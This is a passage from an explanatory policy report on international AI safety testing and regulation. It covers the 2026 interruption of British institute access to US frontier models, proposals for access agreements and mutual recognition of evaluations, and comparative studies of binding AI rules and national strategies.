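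On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The restored access also covers Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The British institute probably went longer without Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, because the company had begun withholding it before Politico's story appeared.

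Reports differ on whether the White House asked the companies or ordered them. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had withdrawn two models under an export control order three months earlier and so had good reason to treat a request as an order.

### American security or allied dependence?

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. This reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could help an attacker. Early access also creates more places from which a spy could steal information. The White House withdrew its request for a delay within weeks.

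Some facts fit this explanation less well. The official said that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model", but the British and American institutes had tested models together before release in 2024, so the policy must be fairly new. The delay also removed much of the value of British testing, since Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already out when the story was published. Testers who receive a model after its release can still warn people about a flaw, but the company can no longer fix it before release. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the American review has a time limit.

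Critics can argue that the episode proved allied testing depends on American permission. One White House office interrupted the testing with a request, and neither British law nor the agreement between the two institutes prevented this. Access returned after a minister lobbied for it. The office could make the same request about the next model.

People who prefer the voluntary arrangement could answer that the lobbying worked quickly and that a British law might not have helped. A company facing a British demand for a model and an American ban on exporting it would almost certainly obey the ban, because breaking American export controls is a crime.

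These explanations are compatible, since a government can have an honest security reason for using a power that its allies cannot resist. The argument about dependence is stronger because it holds whatever the motive was. Developers often name outside testers in the documents they publish with new models, so readers can use these to check whether the British institute's restored access is secure. If the institute is missing from several in a row, the restored access has not lasted.

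### What agreed access would require

Britain and the United States could replace goodwill with a written agreement. It would have to settle several practical matters.

1. *Which models and when.* The British institute might receive every model above an agreed computing-power threshold three weeks before release, for instance.
2. *What kind of access.* An ordinary customer account shows how well a model refuses dangerous requests. Testers who want to know what the model could do for someone who got around its protections need a version without them.
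3. *Security.* The United States would want to know who handles the model and where. Both sides would also need a rule on who hears first if British testers use the model to find a flaw in American software.
4. *American priority.* The United States could keep the right to test first, but with a fixed limit, such as 14 days, and a duty to give reasons for any extension. This would address the concern that the official described without leaving Britain to wait indefinitely.

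Such an agreement would bind the two governments, but the companies could still refuse to give access. Britain could address this by making access a condition of selling advanced models in the country. This would be riskier for Britain than for the EU, because the British market is much smaller and a company might delay its release there rather than comply. A law would therefore strengthen the institute's position, but it could not replace an agreement with Washington.

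Butcher reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while President Trump thinks American developers should largely regulate themselves. An agreement limited to access may be easier to reach than common standards, since companies would need to do little more than they were already doing in 2024.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute should also do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping private testing firms in Britain to grow and researching ways to verify what AI developers are doing. This would make the institute less vulnerable, but ministers would still not know from this work what the next model can do before its release.

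### What mutual recognition would require

If Japan's AI institute accepted the British institute's test of a model instead of repeating it, companies would save time and smaller institutes could rely on larger ones. Similarly, the EU and the United States have accepted each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people since 2019. The American regulator first spent about five years assessing the inspectors of every EU country.

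The AI institutes are at a much earlier stage. The July guidance begins to set common methods, but only for automated capability tests. The institutes would also have to agree on what a score means, which the guidance does not cover.

Recognition also depends on how much an institute reveals. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should share enough information for others to understand and trust their results, but accepts that some details have to stay secret, such as questions about biological weapons or methods for breaking a model's protections. An institute that relies on such a test would have to trust the people who ran it or see the secret material itself. The common summary that Christoph proposed for European evaluations would help institutes share the information that can be made public.

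That trust needs some basis, but nobody inspects the testing institutes the way FATF's assessors inspect countries' financial rules. A government might reasonably hesitate to accept results from a centre whose staff report informally to the White House, or from any institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the developer's next model.

Finally, governments need to be able to act on a result they recognise. If the British institute found that a model gave expert help with a virus and every other member accepted the finding, the EU could order the developer to reduce the risk. Most of the other members would have no law that required the company to respond.

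## Twenty governments compared on what is binding

Most governments that run an AI testing institute have no law that lets them act on its results. To find out how common such gaps are, Schwab and colleagues read the rules of twenty jurisdictions section by section. Comparing this many is a useful check on individual cases, since a researcher can easily find two or three countries that support almost any conclusion about convergence.

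### How the researchers counted

The twenty governments are the EU, four European countries (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), five in Asia (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Singapore), two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates), and Australia. None of them hosts a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The researchers also wanted a range of regions, and languages they could read, so the sample isn't random, and they warn against generalising from it.

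They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas.

1. *Systemic risk assessment.* Someone must assess dangers to a whole sector or to society.
2. *Evaluation and verification.* Someone must test a model or check claims about it.
3. *Prohibitions.* The rules ban a use, an ability or a result, or say who watches for breaches.
4. *Serious incident reporting.* Someone must notify a named body after a death, a major disruption of infrastructure or a comparable harm.

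The documents included statutes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills still before parliament. A document about AI in general counted only if it addressed a danger specific to general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons. The unit of analysis was the *provision*, normally one section of a document.

The researchers also recorded where they found no rule. They logged a "confirmed absence" only after running the same search terms for every government, examining every type of official source and sending the results to an outside expert. In other inventories of AI policy, readers cannot tell a country without a rule from one nobody searched. The final dataset has 587 records, made up of 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

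Anthropic's Claude helped find and code 471 of these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. The team used machine translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so the records for Germany and South Korea are somewhat more likely to contain errors.

### Many rules, few of them binding

Sixteen jurisdictions act in at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, and the difference appears to be Germany, which reaches three only if EU law is counted. Chile is among the sixteen because of a bill that has not passed.

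Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty governments have no binding provision at national level, and the number of provisions a government has is a poor guide to how many are binding.

| Government | Provisions | Binding | Source of the binding ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 45 | 8 or fewer | Rules for particular sectors |
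| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Online Safety Act 2023, Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Rules for online intermediaries |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI Basic Act and its decree |
| France and Germany | 15 together | 0 of their own | EU law applies directly |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | None |

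Britain has nearly three times as many provisions as South Korea, but none of Britain's twelve binding provisions puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The figure of 22 per cent is only a rough measure because each section counts once. A ministry that divides its guidance into twenty short sections adds more to the total than a parliament that passes one strict clause. The 297 non-binding provisions also include bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would become binding if passed. The finding that ten governments have no binding rule is more reliable because it does not depend on how documents are divided into sections.

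### Definitions where they matter least

All but three of the twenty governments (Peru, South Africa and Switzerland) have at least one official definition of general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. The researchers checked the 52 definitions they found for six features of such models: large scale, ability to do many kinds of task, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact. Only the EU's definitions cover all six, and Australia's cover five. Eighteen of the 52 cover none, because they define generative AI by what it produces.

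Fifteen of the seventeen governments decide what a rule covers based on whether a model matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger (their computing-power thresholds) or a decision by officials. Singapore's framework, which uses a content test, covers a small tool that only makes pictures but not a model that performs many tasks without generating content.

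Five of the 20 binding instruments define the class of AI they apply to, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in the documents where precision has the least effect.

That criticism is fair for laws aimed at developers, who need to know whether a duty applies to their model, but it is weaker for other laws. A criminal law against AI-generated sexual images of children can describe the images without defining a general-purpose model. Many of the binding provisions are of this kind because they appear in laws on elections, courts, crime or online safety.

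### What reaches the companies that build models

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow the organisation responsible for a system to assess itself. Most provisions name a type of test but do not define a pass. Only two, one from the EU and one from Britain, mention testing whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they could not do otherwise.

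According to the paper's abstract, the EU is the only jurisdiction with a binding duty for model developers to evaluate their models. The detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty, but that article concerns certification, which is voluntary in South Korea, so the abstract is probably right. The EU lets developers do the required testing themselves, although its AI Office can also run its own tests.

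The results of a risk assessment often stay inside the organisation that carries it out. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send them to an authority. Another 46 per cent assign the assessment to a public body, but none of those bodies has to do it before a model is released.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban an ability and 13 ban a result. Officials can test for an ability before release, but they can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. One prohibition concerns biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns offensive hacking, but the researchers left out defence and national security law, which may contain some such bans. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 do not specify how to detect a breach.

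Ten governments have no incident reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

### Duties follow the old supervisors

Schwab and colleagues describe an overall pattern in which governments address the same four subjects in similar words but differ in who has to do what and whether anyone can enforce it. They attribute this to governments working through institutions they already have. Of the 144 public bodies in the dataset, about four in five are older than the AI work they now do, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Duties therefore fall on firms that older authorities already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and suppliers to government.

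Financial regulation shows why issuing guidance is attractive. Five of the documents come from the financial sector, and none is a statute. Yet four of them contain 15 of the 55 recommendations backed by an authority with enforcement powers. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, so the guidance has an effect without a new law.

The disadvantage is that the duty extends only as far as the supervisor's authority. Suppose an update causes a general-purpose model to give wrong advice about debts, and a Korean bank and an unlicensed advice website both use it. Under voluntary guidelines from January 2026, the bank should report the fault immediately to the financial supervisor if it could grow into a systemic risk, but the guidelines don't apply to the website. When the researchers finished their work, the AI Basic Act had no incident reporting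 channel for the developer either, although the government was consulting on a notice that might add one for the largest models. No Korean authority would therefore be responsible for noticing that the two cases had the same cause.

Old reporting rules also still cover only the events they were written for, so a model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone. Governments can easily widen the use of existing reporting channels to fix this. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, has told firms to report suspected fraud involving generative AI or deepfakes through its existing channel.

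The researchers offer their account of borrowed institutions as a hypothesis, and their choice of sample suggests another explanation. They picked places that host no frontier developer, so these governments have few developers to regulate and many banks and platforms. The study doesn't cover the American states that put binding duties on developers. But the EU and South Korea also host no frontier developer and still wrote rules for developers, so the lack of a local one can't be the whole explanation.

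These governments may not have made a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people deploy AI, because those countries have little power over how companies build it. Most provisions in the dataset already focus on deployment.

### When advice works like law

The study records what documents require, and practice may be stricter or looser. Japan has no binding provision in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass tests before the government will use a product. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's AI guidance, although the guidance is not formally law. Chile's consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves, and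 businesses that first resisted now follow the recommendation.

These examples mean that the 22 per cent figure understates the pressure on some companies. Elsewhere the law may be weaker than it appears, because a binding duty has little effect if the authority enforcing it lacks staff. The researchers did not record the authorities' budgets or expertise, and they interviewed experts on only three countries: Canada, Chile and Japan. They also stopped collecting data on 30 July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

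The four areas and six features come partly from the EU's AI Act, along with OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was likely to score best, as the researchers acknowledge. A government that addresses the same danger differently might score nothing. For example, a duty to report near misses would not count, because the OECD definition of a serious incident used in the comparison requires actual harm.

Twelve documents were in the dataset only because they defined a narrower category such as generative AI. Removing them made the main pattern slightly stronger, so their inclusion does not explain it. This check does not rule out the larger influence of the European and OECD starting point.

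### What national strategies have in common

A second count covers far more countries but much weaker documents. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories for a national AI strategy and found that 95 had one. They analysed 74 strategies they could obtain in English, including some updated versions, plus three regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They listed themes as they read, then marked each one as present or absent in each strategy.

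| Theme | Strategies, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 strategies mentioned public consultation or focused on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments.

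The counts fit that worry but can't confirm it. A government may leave human rights out of its AI strategy because its constitution already protects them, and many governments cover national security in a separate strategy. The method also gives a single sentence on ethics the same score as a whole chapter. Strategies rarely bind anyone, so the study measures convergence in form only.

Faveri and Bhasin also say that convergence sped up after 2020. Their evidence is thin because they plotted the number of mentions each year without adjusting for how many strategies came out that year. They had 18 strategies from 2019 and only three from 2017. They considered using percentages but decided the yearly numbers were too small.

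The regional comparison is more relevant to borrowing. African national strategies matched the African Union's most closely, even though the Union cannot make its members follow it. The suggested reason is that governments with few AI specialists used the regional text as a template. This would fit the finding that American legislatures with fewer resources copy more.

The dates weaken the argument, however. The African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, and some members had published theirs years earlier, Mauritius in 2018. The EU document in the comparison is from 2025, later than nearly all the national strategies. Member states may have followed an earlier European plan, or the Commission may have followed the member states.

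### What "safety" means in each place

The word counts by Guo and Zhang, which placed "safety" near different terms in European, American and Chinese policy texts, depend on a score. It measures how much more often two words appear close together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log[P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. "Safety" and "health" scored 0.52 in the EU texts, "safety" and "robustness" 0.38 in the American ones, and the Chinese words for safety and stability scored 0.24.

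The American score is based on very little evidence. "Robustness" occurs in 15 of the 15-word stretches, which is the number a single mention produces when the window moves one word at a time. The same is true of "reliability", the next word on the American list. The European link is much better supported, since "health" occurs in 975 stretches, 715 of which also contain "safety".

The study also mapped which terms are best connected to other important terms. In the EU texts these are product certification terms, such as "conformity assessment". In the American texts they are fields of use, such as education, employment and finance, and in the Chinese texts they concern generated content and its labelling. This matches what is known of the three systems, but the American evidence is also thin here, because "finance" appears only six times.

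Guo and Zhang argue that, because of these differences, technical adjustments cannot reconcile the three governments' rules, a condition they call "structural incommensurability". The contrast that matters for allied governments is between Europe and America, and the study is weakest on America. The conclusion also seems too strong, because testing institutes in Britain, Japan and Singapore have run the same tests on the same models despite working under quite different legal systems.

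### Copying or coincidence

None of these three studies compares the wording of one country's rules with another's, so none can show whether a government borrowed a rule or wrote a similar one independently. One clue in the twenty-jurisdiction study is that the EU's high-risk category has spread to other countries, but no other government in the sample has adopted the EU's class of general-purpose AI models by name. Official definitions elsewhere are mostly of "generative AI", a term that was already in common use.

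*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares the public lists on which governments record the AI systems they use. It treats the appearance of similar lists close together in time or place as an "exploratory" sign of diffusion, not as a test of how the idea spread.

Matching phrases, which researchers have used to trace borrowing between state bills, are better evidence than shared topics. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the identical sequences of five, eight and ten words that American states share in their advice to schools. It gives an example of text that West Virginia and Utah share with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. A count of shared topics would have shown only that both states had written about AI in schools.

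Researchers could now do the same for governments. Schwab and colleagues have published the text of all 52 definitions, with English translations of those in other languages. A search for shared phrases would show which definitions came from a common source, though less reliably for the translated ones. The text of the 382 provisions would be more revealing, but the team releases it only on request.
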